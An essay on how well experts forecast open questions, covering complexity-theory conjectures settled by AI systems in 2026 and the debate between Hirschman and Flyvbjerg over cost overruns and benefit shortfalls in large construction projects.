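In the early 1980s most theorists wrongly doubted that a computer with very little memory could confirm that a maze has no way through, even with the help of lucky guesses. The obvious method is to point to an unbroken wall between entrance and exit, but the wall may be far too long to store in memory. According to Richard Lipton's *Guessing the Truth*, Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi found a way to count rooms instead, which requires storing only a few numbers at a time. The computer works out how many rooms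 lie within one step of the entrance, uses that number to find how many lie within two, and continues until it has the total number of reachable rooms. Then it goes through the rooms in order, guessing a path to each one it can reach. If it reaches as many rooms as the total and the exit is not among them, the maze has no way through.

The second case concerns *interactive proofs*, in which a checker with limited time puts randomly chosen questions to a prover who has unlimited computing power but may lie. For most of the 1980s theorists expected interactive proofs to add little to NP, and in 1988 Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser described an oracle for which that was true. By the end of 1989 Fortnow had helped to find a much stronger method, and Adi Shamir had used it to prove that IP=PSPACE. The checker can therefore confirm the answer to any problem, such as who wins from a given position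 in a very large board game, that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the solution takes. The checker turns the claim into a polynomial and asks the prover for its value at random points, which almost always exposes a false claim.

In 1957 Warren Hirsch made a conjecture about the simplex method, which solves planning problems by moving from corner to corner along the edges of a many-sided solid. He guessed that in a solid with *n* faces in *d* dimensions, any two corners are at most *n* − *d* edges apart. A cube, for example, has six faces in three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart. In 2010 Francisco Santos disproved the conjecture by finding a solid with 86 faces in 43 dimensions in which two corners are at least 44 edges apart, more than the 43 that Hirsch's limit allows. *Guessing the Truth* describes the conjecture as something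 people had believed for a very long time, but a commenter on the post remembered many believers, many disbelievers, and many people who were both. Such memories are weaker evidence of what people expected than forecasts written down at the time.

The fourth case surprised few people. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena proved that a computer can always tell quickly whether a number is prime. Computers had been doing this since the 1970s with tests that use random numbers and have a tiny chance of error. Gary Miller had also shown in 1976 that a fast test without randomness exists if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. With two such strong hints, theorists had good reason to expect the answer. (In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic and the company's AI proved that hypothesis too, so Miller's test no longer depends on an assumption.)

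These four cases can't show how often guesses are wrong. Lipton's list has about a dozen other examples, nearly all of them wrong guesses, because he was arguing that mathematicians guess less well than they think. A later post on the same blog, *Guess Which Way?* (2024), adds the four-colour theorem, which most people had guessed correctly.

The list does show how a wrong guess can delay an answer by years. The topologist Christopher Zeeman spent almost ten years trying to prove that a certain kind of knot can't come undone. He then tried to prove the opposite and succeeded within hours.

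### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published results that an unreleased model of its own had found on 372 open problems in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

The best known of these results in computer science is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns a problem that can be pictured as a map of towns joined by roads, where every town must get one of a fixed set of colours. Each road has a rule that pairs off the colours, so that if one end is red, the other must be, say, blue. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find, because one town's colour determines its neighbours' colours, and so on across the map. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes extremely hard when even the best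 colouring breaks a few rules. With enough colours, distinguishing a map where some colouring obeys 99% of the rules from one where none obeys more than 1% would be as hard as the hardest problems in NP.

The proof means that, for many optimisation problems, a standard approximation method is already as good as any fast method can be, unless P=NP. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, never doubted the conjecture, while many of her colleagues did. Some of the doubt came from an algorithm that Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer had found by 2010, which solves these colouring problems much faster than trying every possibility. *Guessing the Truth* concluded at the time that the conjecture was "unlikely to be true". That conclusion was too strong, because a problem can have such an algorithm and still be as hard as the hardest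 problems in NP.

One of the other results shows that random numbers never help a computer with very little memory to solve more yes-or-no problems. Aaronson says that this was never in serious doubt, although a whole community had been working on the proof. Another result answers a question that he and Greg Kuperberg asked in 2007, whether a quantum computer can quickly carry out any quantum operation if it can consult a suitable table of ordinary yes-or-no answers. It can, although most of the people he knew expected that it could not. The proof gives no efficient way to build the table, so the discovery does not yet make anything easier in practice.

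Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. To prove the same for fractions, they hoped to find a suitable formula that picks out the whole numbers from among the fractions, but nobody could. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, explain that OpenAI's proof for fractions does not need such a formula. The missing formula had blocked only one route to a proof, as Branwen's argument about technology would suggest.

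### Three failed conjectures about hardness

The run of posts ending with Computational Complexity's *A More Impressive Use of AI than Proving the Unique Game Conjecture* (2026) includes a note that Bill Gasarch had written about two years earlier but never posted, endorsing three widely held beliefs about how slow the best algorithms must be. The note is good evidence about expectations because he wrote it before anyone knew the answers. All three beliefs turned out to be false within about a week of each other.

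The first belief was about *3SUM*, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. A known method takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and theorists conjectured that no method could lower the exponent by any fixed amount. Anthropic found one that takes about *n* to the power 1.9992. The second was about finding the shortest route between every pair of places in a network of *n* places, where the conjectured limit was *n*³. Anthropic lowered the exponent to 2.9995, at least for distances that are whole numbers.

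The third was the *exponential time hypothesis*. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for *n* true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of simple conditions. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. Better methods lower the exponent to some fraction of *n*, and the hypothesis was that no method can bring that fraction down towards zero. OpenAI found one that does, with an exponent of roughly *n* × log log *n* / √log *n*.

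Gasarch scored himself "1-for-4", counting the Unique Games Conjecture as his success. Ryan Williams did better, since he had long disbelieved the strong exponential time hypothesis. The new algorithm refutes the ordinary exponential time hypothesis, and therefore also the strong one, which implies it.

All three conjectures were wrong as exact mathematical statements, but a programmer who relied on them would have lost nothing, because the practical gains are tiny. For a list of a million numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM saves about 1% of the steps, if the two methods are otherwise equally fast. With a million variables, the exponent for 3-SAT is still 97% of *n*, even on the generous assumption that the formula for the exponent has no hidden constant. Fortnow predicts that the algorithm will never beat the programs engineers already use.

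They matter more as evidence about one style of argument, which concludes that no faster algorithm exists because many people have looked for one and failed. Gasarch's note gave this reason for all three beliefs, and the case for P≠NP relies partly on it too. For P≠NP, Gasarch also gave a reason he found stronger: a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, whereas one for 3SUM would do so for only 15 to 20 problems. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P≠NP from 97% to 95% after the exponential time hypothesis was refuted. By Bayes' theorem, that change is right for someone who thinks the news was about 1.7 times as likely if P=NP as if P≠NP.

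### Two expected answers in November

In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence announced that it had used a Claude model to prove a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. The conjecture is about low-degree polynomials that take *n* bits, each 0 or 1, and produce a number between 0 and 1. According to the conjecture, if the polynomial's value varies noticeably from one random input to another, at least one bit must have a noticeable influence on it. The simplest case is a weighted average. If a million random bits have equal weight, their average hardly varies, and it can vary much only if some bit has a large weight.

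Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains the connection with quantum computers. When a quantum computer looks up a few bits, its chance of answering "yes" is a low-degree polynomial in all the bits it could have looked up. An ordinary computer can therefore find the most influential bit, look it up, and repeat until the remaining bits hardly affect the answer. This works for most inputs, so no quantum computer has an enormous advantage at deciding a yes-or-no property of random data. Most experts had not expected such an advantage. The quantum method for factoring large numbers is unaffected because it relies on data with a regular pattern.

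The second answer was VP≠VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. It compares two ways of turning a square table of numbers, or matrix, into a single number. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, they are:

- determinant = *ad* − *bc*
- permanent = *ad* + *bc*

If the rows are 2, 3 and 4, 5, the determinant is 10 − 12 = −2 and the permanent is 10 + 12 = 22. A larger table has one product for every way of choosing one number from each row and column. The determinant adds some of these products and subtracts the others, while the permanent adds them all. A 20 by 20 table has about 2.4 billion billion products.

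The minus signs make the determinant much easier to compute than the permanent. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another doesn't change the determinant, so a computer can first turn most of the entries into zeros. In the example, subtracting twice the top row from the bottom row gives 2, 3 and 0, −1. The determinant is still −2, but the permanent has changed from 22 to −2, so this shortcut doesn't work for the permanent. A determinant takes a few thousand multiplications for a 20 by 20 table. The best known methods for the permanent take about 2ⁿ steps for an *n* by *n* table.

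Valiant conjectured that there is no shortcut for computing the permanent of a table of numbers. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and, a few hours later, OpenAI proved that any method built from additions and multiplications needs more steps than any fixed power of *n*, the number of rows. Theorists had expected this result, but not its timing. Anthropic's bound grows like 2 to the power (log *n*)^(4/3), and OpenAI's like 2 to the power (log *n*)^(5/4). Both are far below 2ⁿ. If the hidden constant in Anthropic's bound is 1, the bound exceeds *n*³ only for tables with more than 134 million rows.

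### Matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform

Multiplying two *n* by *n* matrices by the school method takes about *n*³ steps. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that *n* to the power 2.81 is enough, and by 1990 others had lowered the exponent to 2.376. Many theorists were confident that it would eventually reach 2. It cannot be lower than 2 because writing down the answer takes *n*² steps. But over the next 36 years it fell only to 2.371. OpenAI's October release then lowered it to 2.25, and on 24 November the company proved that 2.25, or 9/4, is the lowest possible exponent.

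| Method | Exponent | Steps when *n* = 10,000, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 1,000 billion |
| Best known in August 2026 | 2.371 | 3 billion |
| Best possible | 2.25 | 1 billion |
| What many theorists hoped for | 2 | 0.1 billion |

Theorists who expected an exponent of 2 were counting on a simplification that does not exist, at least for methods built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Someone who instead extrapolated the progress since 1990 would have expected the exponent to take about 900 years to reach 2.25. Aaronson had been sceptical of colleagues who were sure of 2. He had noticed that there was no strong argument for it, though he had none against it.

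The *Fourier transform* breaks a signal, such as a recorded sound, into its separate frequencies. Since the 1960s computers have used a method that takes about *N* log *N* steps for *N* measurements, and theorists generally thought it was the best possible. On the same day as the matrix result, OpenAI proved that the minimum is roughly *N* times the square root of log *N*, if each step adds fixed multiples of two numbers. For a million measurements, again ignoring constants, that is 4.5 million steps instead of 20 million. The proof includes a matching lower bound, so no further simplification of this kind remains.

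Gasarch's rule of thumb for guessing which bounds are final was that the true answer is probably a "pretty" number. The rule worked for matrix multiplication, where the exponent 2.371 was ugly and 2.25 turned out to be exact. It failed for multiplying whole numbers, where *n* log *n* looked pretty enough to be final until OpenAI lowered the power of the logarithm from 1 to very slightly less than 1.

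### Weaknesses in cryptography

Anyone who uses encryption relies on there being no undiscovered simplification that would break it. On 25 November Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain, from several reliable sources, that AI companies had found something important in this area. Rumours soon spread that Anthropic could factor large numbers quickly, which would break much of the encryption on the internet. Quanta Magazine reported that the company's announcement the following Monday was far milder. Its algorithm would break an encryption system that few people use, and would need a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe.

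On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had also found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography now protecting the internet. They said the public faced no immediate threat but did not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot compare the findings with what experts expected of those algorithms.

### Expected and actual answers

The table leaves out the cryptography for that reason. "Expected" means what most experts appear to have thought.

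| Question | Expected | Answer | Surprise in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a computer with little memory confirm that a maze has no way through? | No | Yes | Simplification |
| Does IP equal PSPACE? | No | Yes | Simplification |
| Is the Hirsch conjecture true? | Divided | No | Obstacle, for believers |
| Is there always a fast test for primes? | Yes | Yes | None |
| **Autumn 2026** | | | |
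| Is the Unique Games Conjecture true? | Divided | Yes | Obstacle, for doubters |
| Does randomness help a computer with little memory? | No | No | None |
| Can a table of yes-or-no answers speed up any quantum operation? | No | Yes | Simplification |
| Is the exponential time hypothesis true? | Yes | No | Simplification |
| Does 3SUM need about *n*² steps? | Yes | No | Simplification, tiny |
| Do all shortest routes need about *n*³ steps? | Yes | No | Simplification, tiny |
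| Is the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture true? | Yes | Yes | None |
| Do VP and VNP differ? | Yes | Yes | None |
| What is the exponent of matrix multiplication? | 2 | 9/4 | Obstacle |
| Does the Fourier transform need *N* log *N* steps? | Yes | No | Simplification |

Of the ten questions from autumn 2026, the experts guessed three correctly and were divided on one. Five of the six wrong guesses were too pessimistic about algorithms, and the sixth, about matrix multiplication, was too optimistic. This agrees with Williams's impression that algorithms surprise theorists more often than lower bounds do.

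Ten questions is a small sample, though, and some are closely related, since the same write-up covers 3SUM and shortest routes. The count also gives every surprise equal weight, even though none of the five new methods has yet made a practical task much easier. The table is therefore less informative for a forecaster interested in practical uses than for a theorist interested in exact statements.

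### Errors of timing

Gasarch recorded three of his own forecasts for the Unique Games Conjecture in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026).

| Year of forecast | Expected a proof by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2011 | Wrong, no proof by then |
| 2016 | 2026 | Right |
| 2026 | 2046 | Right as worded |

He admits that his third forecast was "right literally but wrong really". In January 2026 he had ten to twenty years in mind, and the proof came out in October. A forecast that something will happen *by* a date can fail only by being too early, so it hides the error of expecting the event too late. He was right about the answer throughout, but his first forecast of when it would be proved was at least 15 years too early, and his last was at least nine years too late.

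Other forecasts show the same reversal. In 2010 New Scientist looked at how long 18 famous conjectures had taken to settle and, as Lipton recalls, gave P versus NP roughly a 50% chance of being solved by 2024. Nobody had solved it by then. But Fortnow wrote in 2022 that AI was a long way from taking one of his papers, filling in the details and verifying the proofs. He has since said he failed to imagine that AI would be finding the proofs itself within five years.

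People closer to the work were surprised over much shorter periods. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that when OpenAI announced the solutions in August 2026, its researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other problems without success and had "no Millennium Prize problems (yet)". The Riemann hypothesis, which is one of them, was proved in November. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that somebody at a dinner the night before the announcement asked whether an AI proof was still several years away, and he replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

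These late errors had a common cause. The same new method of finding proofs led to the solution of all four of Gasarch's conjectures within 26 days. If each conjecture had a 1% chance of being solved each year, as in the model of Hisano and Sornette, and the four were independent, the chance of this would be less than one in a trillion. The model failed because they were not independent. Forecasters who studied each problem separately could judge its difficulty well and still miss a simplification in how people do mathematics.

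It is also hard to guess which problem will be solved first. In 1900 David Hilbert thought that a question about certain numbers built from powers might prove harder than the Riemann hypothesis. Aleksandr Gelfond and Theodor Schneider answered it in 1934, when the Riemann hypothesis was still unproven.

### Lower bounds that seemed out of reach

Before 2026 theorists had good reason to think that strong lower bounds would take a very long time. They knew of barriers to whole families of methods, and decades of effort had produced only weak results. One measure of progress is how large a determinant has to be to reproduce the permanent of an *n* by *n* matrix. Until October 2026 the best proven lower bound on that size was about *n*². OpenAI's release raised it to *n*³, and seven weeks later the proofs of VP≠VNP raised it beyond every fixed power of *n*.

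Gasarch's reaction to the matrix result was like one of Clarke's failures of imagination. He writes on Computational Complexity that he expected that after October either somebody would improve on 2.25, or nobody would for some time and he would begin to suspect that it was the final answer. It never occurred to him that anyone might prove it was. He compares himself to the early geometers who were sure that a ruler and compass can't divide every angle into three equal parts, but had no idea what a proof of impossibility would look like.

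The new results refute the general claim that proofs of this kind are beyond reach. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim about P≠NP, because both results concern computers that work only with arithmetic. An ordinary computer can also inspect the individual digits of a number, and may find shortcuts that way. Fortnow gives an example of the difference in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). A computer can test whether an arithmetic formula always gives zero by trying a few random numbers, since a formula that is not always zero rarely gives zero on them. The matching question for logical formulas, whether any inputs make one true, is as hard as any problem in NP. Fortnow thinks the new proofs offer no way to handle the full power of ordinary computation, and that P versus NP remains "far out of reach".

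Aaronson drew the opposite lesson and became more optimistic, because he had thought the matrix bound nearly as hard to prove as P≠NP, and OpenAI proved it. Both problems may be easier than he thought, which would support his optimism. Or he may have been wrong only in thinking them similarly hard, in which case P≠NP may be as far away as ever. The matrix proof alone doesn't show which is true. A good test would be a proof that ordinary computers also need about *n* to the power 2.25 steps to multiply matrices. Gasarch reports that "the good money" expects this to be true but not proved for a long time. His own advice, perhaps half joking, is to wait 35 days.

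### Which questions get settled first

OpenAI's 372 results would be a larger sample for estimating how often mathematicians guess right, but OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many conjectures it proved and how many it refuted. The closest figures come from Leech and colleagues, who report that 78 of the results, or 21%, are counterexamples. The rest are general proofs, which can also disprove a statement, so the share of refutations may be higher than 21%. Even an exact figure would not show how often the results surprised mathematicians, because they pose some problems as open questions without favouring either answer, and they may have doubted a conjecture long before anyone refuted it.

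The 372 are also far from a random sample. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, and the company reported no results for more than 90% of them. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, which suggests that the rate can depend heavily on the choice of problems. Aaronson was surprised that his conjecture with Ambainis was missing from the October release. He assumed that OpenAI had tried it, and wondered whether it was really so much harder than the problems the model had solved.

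This kind of selection can make experts look much worse than they are. Suppose mathematicians have 1,000 open conjectures, of which 900 are true. Using a new method, they prove 45 of the true ones (5%) and refute 30 of the false ones (30%), because a single counterexample is enough to refute a conjecture. Of the 75 conjectures settled so far, 40% were wrong, although the experts were wrong about only 10% of the whole list.

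For questions about how fast a computer can solve a problem, the same effect would exaggerate the number of undiscovered simplifications. A claim that no fast algorithm exists is usually easier to refute than to prove, as Aaronson argued, so the five pessimistic errors in the table may partly reflect which questions were easiest to settle. The lower bounds from November are some evidence against this, since they show that the new methods can also prove such claims.

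In a fairer test, theorists would write down a probability and a range of dates for each of several hundred open questions before the answers arrive. Someone could then follow the whole list, including the questions that stay open. Williams's published estimates and Gasarch's unposted note are small examples, useful mainly because they were written before October 2026.

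## The record of large construction projects

Governments rarely pay for a dam or a railway without an estimate of its cost and how much people will use it. Planners have therefore been recording forecasts for about a century, which mathematicians have hardly ever done for their open questions. If the estimates were honest, comparing them with the results shows whether the surprises mostly helped or mostly hurt.

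### Two errors that might cancel

In *The principle of the hiding hand* (1967), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that planners underestimate both the difficulties of a project and their own ability to solve them. He had studied eleven projects financed by the World Bank, mostly in poor countries.

His main example was the Karnaphuli paper mill in East Pakistan (now Bangladesh), which opened in 1953 and made its pulp from the vast bamboo forests upriver. In the mill's seventh year, the species that supplied about 85% of its raw material flowered and died, which happens only once every 50 to 70 years. People knew that this bamboo dies after flowering and grows back from seed, but not that the dead stems would fall apart on their way down the river or that the new shoots would need years to reach a usable size.

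The mill's managers first imported pulp, which was expensive. Then they arranged to collect bamboo from villages all over East Pakistan, where waterways made transport cheap, and cut other timber in the hills. They also started research on faster-growing plants and got permission for a trial plantation of six square miles. Hirschman thought the mill might eventually have a more varied supply than its planners had intended.

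Hirschman suspected that this pattern was general. "Creativity always comes as a surprise to us", he wrote, so nobody dares to count on it when deciding whether to start a project. A planner who foresaw that the bamboo would die, but not how the managers would respond, would have rejected the mill, while a planner who foresaw neither would have built it. Hirschman called whatever conceals the difficulties the *Hiding Hand*, after Adam Smith's invisible hand.

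This claim covers both undiscovered obstacles and undiscovered simplifications. It resembles a result from the timing model, in which a forecaster who ignored both got a better median than one who allowed for just one of them. But the two errors cancel only if they are about the same size. Hirschman warned that people have to be "rather lucky" to stumble into problems they can solve, and that low cost estimates combined with exaggerated benefits had often led to disaster.

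The mill's own success has varied over time. Banglapedia's *Karnafuli Paper Mills* puts its losses at about 162 million taka a year for most of the 1970s, but says it had fully recovered by 1991 and was producing close to capacity. *Is Karnaphuli Paper Mills going bust?* (Hasan, 2019) reports that by 2019 output was falling and losses were growing again. These later troubles came mostly from lost customers and old machinery, and had little to do with bamboo.

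### Flyvbjerg's test

*The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* (2016) compares estimates with results for 2,062 projects in 104 countries, dating from 1927 to 2013. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, gathered the data with colleagues over 20 years. He divided each project's actual construction cost, adjusted for inflation, by the estimate at the time of the decision to build, so a result of 1.40 means that the project cost 40% more than planned. He measured benefits by use, such as traffic on a road or power from a dam, and divided the actual figure by the forecast, normally for the first year.

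| Type of project | Projects with cost data | Actual cost ÷ estimate | Projects with benefit data | Actual benefit ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 243 | 1.96 | 84 | 0.89 |
| Bus rapid transit | 6 | 1.41 | 4 | 0.42 |
| Rail | 264 | 1.40 | 74 | 0.66 |
| Tunnels | 48 | 1.36 | 23 | 0.81 |
| Power plants | 100 | 1.36 | 23 | 0.94 |
| Buildings | 24 | 1.36 | 20 | 0.99 |
| Bridges | 49 | 1.32 | 26 | 0.96 |
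| Roads | 869 | 1.24 | 532 | 0.96 |
| All | 1,603 | 1.39 | 786 | 0.90 |

Flyvbjerg reasoned that if Hirschman was right, unexpected benefits should outweigh unexpected costs. For every type of project, average benefits fell short of forecasts and average costs exceeded them. If there were no real gap, chance would produce one this large less than once in 10,000 tries. His test compares the projects' ranks instead of their averages, so a few enormous overruns alone could not have produced the result.

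Some of these figures are weaker than others. The figure for bus rapid transit benefits comes from four projects. Roads make up two-thirds of the benefit data, and their traffic forecasts were only 4% too high on average. Flyvbjerg had both cost and benefit data for just 327 projects, so the table mostly compares the costs of some projects with the benefits of others.

The 327 projects are the best evidence of optimist bias. Their costs averaged 1.53 times the estimate and their benefits 0.89 times the forecast, and in about 80% of them the benefits did not make up for the costs. Obstacles add more than simplifications save, so an average overrun can occur without any bias. But if planners had been equally likely to err in either direction, the split should have been close to even rather than 80 to 20.

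Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, find that 78% of the same 327 projects fit what they call the Malevolent Hiding Hand, which conceals both the difficulties and the planners' inability to overcome them. The Great Belt bridge in Denmark is among the other 22%. It cost 45% more than planned, but its benefits were 90% higher than forecast.

*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) concludes from the same collection that planners typically overstate benefit-cost ratios by 50% to 200%. That seems too high for roads, where dividing the averages in the table gives about 29%. It also puts the average overrun for dams at 85%, compared with 96% in the 2016 paper. Neither difference changes the direction of the result. Flyvbjerg's collection has since grown to more than 23,000 projects, according to an interview by Jakobsen and Mortensen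 (2026), *For lidt "skin in the game" i offentlige megaprojekter*.

### Choosing cases by their outcome

Flyvbjerg also accuses Hirschman of *sampling on the dependent variable*, which means choosing cases by the outcome one is trying to explain. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein illustrate the error with a researcher who studies only successful entrepreneurs, finds that most are very optimistic, and concludes that optimism leads to success.

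Studying only successful founders can badly mislead a researcher. Suppose 1,000 optimists and 100 cautious people start companies, and 50 of the optimists and 10 of the cautious people succeed. Optimists then make up 83% of the successful founders, even though a cautious founder was twice as likely to succeed.

The evidence against Hirschman comes largely from his own papers, which his biographer Jeremy Adelman examined. Many of the managers Hirschman interviewed told him their projects had failed. Walter Salant, a colleague at the Brookings Institution, warned him that he was discussing only cases where people had underestimated both the difficulties and their ability to solve them. Hirschman admitted in private that he had wanted "to emphasize unexpected successes", but did not tell his readers. He also required every project to have been operating for several years, which would have excluded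 any that collapsed during construction.

Clarke's and Branwen's examples have the same weakness. Flyvbjerg accepts that the Hiding Hand exists and disputes only that it is typical.

### What the overruns leave out

Hirschman's defenders reply that Flyvbjerg tested a claim Hirschman did not make. Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, calls that claim a straw man because Hirschman cared about how people solve problems, and comparing costs and benefits doesn't show how a project was managed. Lepenies (2018) also criticizes the statistical method and defends Hirschman's principle. Sunstein himself had earlier told Flyvbjerg that Hirschman was describing a mechanism, more like a novelist than a scientist with a hypothesis.

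Flyvbjerg relies heavily on Hirschman's statement in his book that people "typically" take on tasks because they don't see the challenge. In the magazine version, Hirschman wrote only that they are "apt to" do so. But he also wrote in the book that he wanted to understand "project behavior in general", so it was fair to ask how general the pattern was.

A better objection is that not all of the 80% are failures. Suppose planners expect a bridge to cost $100 million and bring $200 million in benefits, and it brings those benefits but costs $130 million. The bridge was still well worth building, but Flyvbjerg counts it on the malevolent side because extra benefits did not cover the extra cost. A bridge that came in under budget, with benefits as forecast, would count on the benevolent side even though it met no unexpected difficulty. So although the test is a good measure of whether planners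 were too optimistic, it is a poor way to judge whether they should have refused to build.

Flyvbjerg answers the complaint about problem-solving in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (2018), arguing that if managers find a cheaper method or attract more users, the costs and benefits already include it. That is true, but they include only the net effect. If a flood in a tunnel threatens to add $80 million to the cost and the engineers deal with it for $30 million, the accounts show a $30 million overrun but not the $50 million saved. The records therefore show whether planners underestimated obstacles or simplifications more, and in most cases it was obstacles, but they don't show how many of each a project met.

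Ika also argues that a project's real benefits may be wider than its traffic or power output. Flyvbjerg cites a review by the transport economist Roger Vickerman, who found that wider benefits, where they exist, typically add 10% to 20%. Adding 20% to the rail figure of 0.66 gives only 0.79. This adjustment would not satisfy everyone. *Abolish, Accept, Apply* (Thiel and Grabher, 2023) describes the Sydney Opera House as probably the most prominent of the "great planning disasters", but ticket sales would hardly measure what the city gained from it.

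Ika also ran his own test, in which World Bank supervisors rated 161 projects from memory. About 13% of the projects were badly managed but successful, which he counted as the Hiding Hand, and about 3% were badly managed and unsuccessful. Flyvbjerg objected that Ika had counted scores of 1 to 3 as failure and 4 to 7 as success, so even random answers would favour success. However, random answers would favour success by only four to three, and Ika found a ratio of about four to one among the badly managed projects.

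Flyvbjerg's objection about the supervisors' memories is more serious. They reported management failures in only about 16% of projects, but more than half of the World Bank dams in a later study cost at least 10% more than planned. Even if the supervisors remembered correctly, something that happened in 13% of cases was not typical.

### World Bank dams

*A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* (Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins, 2023) provides the best evidence for Hirschman's view. The study examined 43 dams completed between 1977 and 2015. It estimated each dam's benefits over its whole life instead of its first year, by calculating what it would have cost to generate the same electricity from fossil fuels.

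Flyvbjerg's own measure gave the opposite result, with costs averaging 1.52 times the estimate and benefits averaging 1.89 times the forecast. The difference was significant only at the 10% level, weaker than the usual 5% standard.

They then sorted the dams by a looser rule. A dam counted as a case of the benevolent hand if it ran more than 10% over budget but its benefits still exceeded its costs, after allowing for the timing of both.

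| | Worth more than it cost | Worth less than it cost |
|---|---|---|
| No large cost overrun | 18 dams | 2 dams |
| Large cost overrun | 14 dams (benevolent) | 9 dams (malevolent) |

The 14 benevolent dams together gained about $11.3 billion, while the nine malevolent ones lost about $2.3 billion. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins go too far in crediting the gain to the managers' ingenuity, because their measure of benefits depends on the price of fuel. A dam could gain from expensive oil even if its managers had solved no problems. A dam could also count as benevolent after earning much less than its planners expected. The gain can be credited to the Hiding Hand only if the planners would have refused to build had they known the true cost, which nobody has shown for these dams.

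In the study, 14 of the 23 dams with large cost overruns were worth building anyway. This supports Hirschman's defenders on one important point, that an overrun is a poor sign that a project was a mistake. But it does not establish the general principle. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins acknowledge that the hiding hand was not typical, since it appeared in only a third of the dams, and that the World Bank appraises projects more carefully than most lenders do.

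### Overruns without undiscovered obstacles

Some overruns have nothing to do with discovery, but others come from facts nobody knew. At the Chukha dam in Bhutan, for example, unexpected geological problems helped push the real cost to 159% above the estimate, although the dam still produced more than it cost.

Sometimes an estimate is too low because the people asking for money knowingly understate the cost, not because they overlook obstacles. In 2013, when a new transport terminal in San Francisco was about $300 million over budget, the former mayor Willie Brown wrote that in civic projects "the first budget is really just a down payment", and that nothing would get approved if people knew the real cost. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein suspect that many cases fall between honest optimism and deceit, because people who want a project to go ahead can come to believe their own figures.

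The project can also change after approval. If a city adds two stations to a railway, the line will cost more than the original estimate, but it may also carry more passengers. Since Flyvbjerg measures from the decision to build, the cost of the extra stations would count as an overrun unless somebody adjusted the estimate. Promoters can exploit such adjustments. Flyvbjerg says the organisers of the 2012 London Olympics turned a large overrun into a small saving by changing the baseline.

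Even unbiased estimates can produce overruns if the lowest one wins. Suppose five contractors bid for a tunnel that will cost $100 million whoever builds it. Each makes an honest estimate, equally likely to fall anywhere between $80 million and $120 million. The bids are correct on average, but the lowest of the five will average about $87 million. If the city accepts it and pays the true cost, the tunnel runs over by about 15%. Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge that the same thing happens when governments build only the projects that look best on paper. Their data can't correct for this, because unbuilt projects have no final cost.

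The trend over time is some evidence about which causes matter. Planners may not know what rock lies under a particular hill, but they have known for decades that tunnels tend to cost more than expected. If ignorance were the main problem, they could have learned to add a suitable allowance. Flyvbjerg found no fall in cost overruns among 1,271 projects that opened between 1927 and 2011, though costs improved by about 0.5% a year among the 327 with complete data. This suggests wishful thinking, politics and selection account for a good part of the average overrun. Nobody has divided the 39% average among these causes, so it does not measure how many obstacles remained undiscovered.

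### Correcting an estimate

*Reference-class forecasting* applies the outside view by adjusting a new estimate in proportion to the average error in the estimates for similar finished projects.

Suppose planners expect a railway to cost $1 billion and to bring benefits worth $1.8 billion, or $1.80 for every dollar spent. The rail projects Flyvbjerg studied cost 1.40 times the estimate on average, so the corrected cost is $1.4 billion. They attracted 0.66 times the expected use, so the corrected benefits are about $1.19 billion. The railway looks likely to return only about 85 cents for every dollar spent, and the planners should probably not build it in this form.

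This assumes that a shortage of passengers in the first year will last, as it often does. More than five years after the Channel Tunnel opened, its trains carried only 45% of the passengers that planners had forecast for the opening year. The correction also gives only an average. A government that wants a budget with, say, an 80% chance of being enough would need to know how widely the overruns varied, and would usually have to set aside more.

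The harder problem is deciding which projects are similar. Several corrections could apply to a dam that planners expect to cost $1 billion and to bring $1.2 billion in benefits.

| Correction | Cost | Benefits | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.00 billion | $1.20 billion | $1.20 |
| All dams in Flyvbjerg's table | $1.96 billion | $1.07 billion | $0.54 |
| World Bank hydropower, costs only | $1.52 billion | $1.20 billion | $0.79 |
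| World Bank hydropower, costs and benefits | $1.52 billion | $2.27 billion | $1.49 |

Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins object to correcting only the costs because, as the last two rows show, that would lead governments to abandon many dams that were worth building. A forecaster who allows for the usual obstacles but not the usual gains makes the pessimist's error, even with good data on the obstacles.

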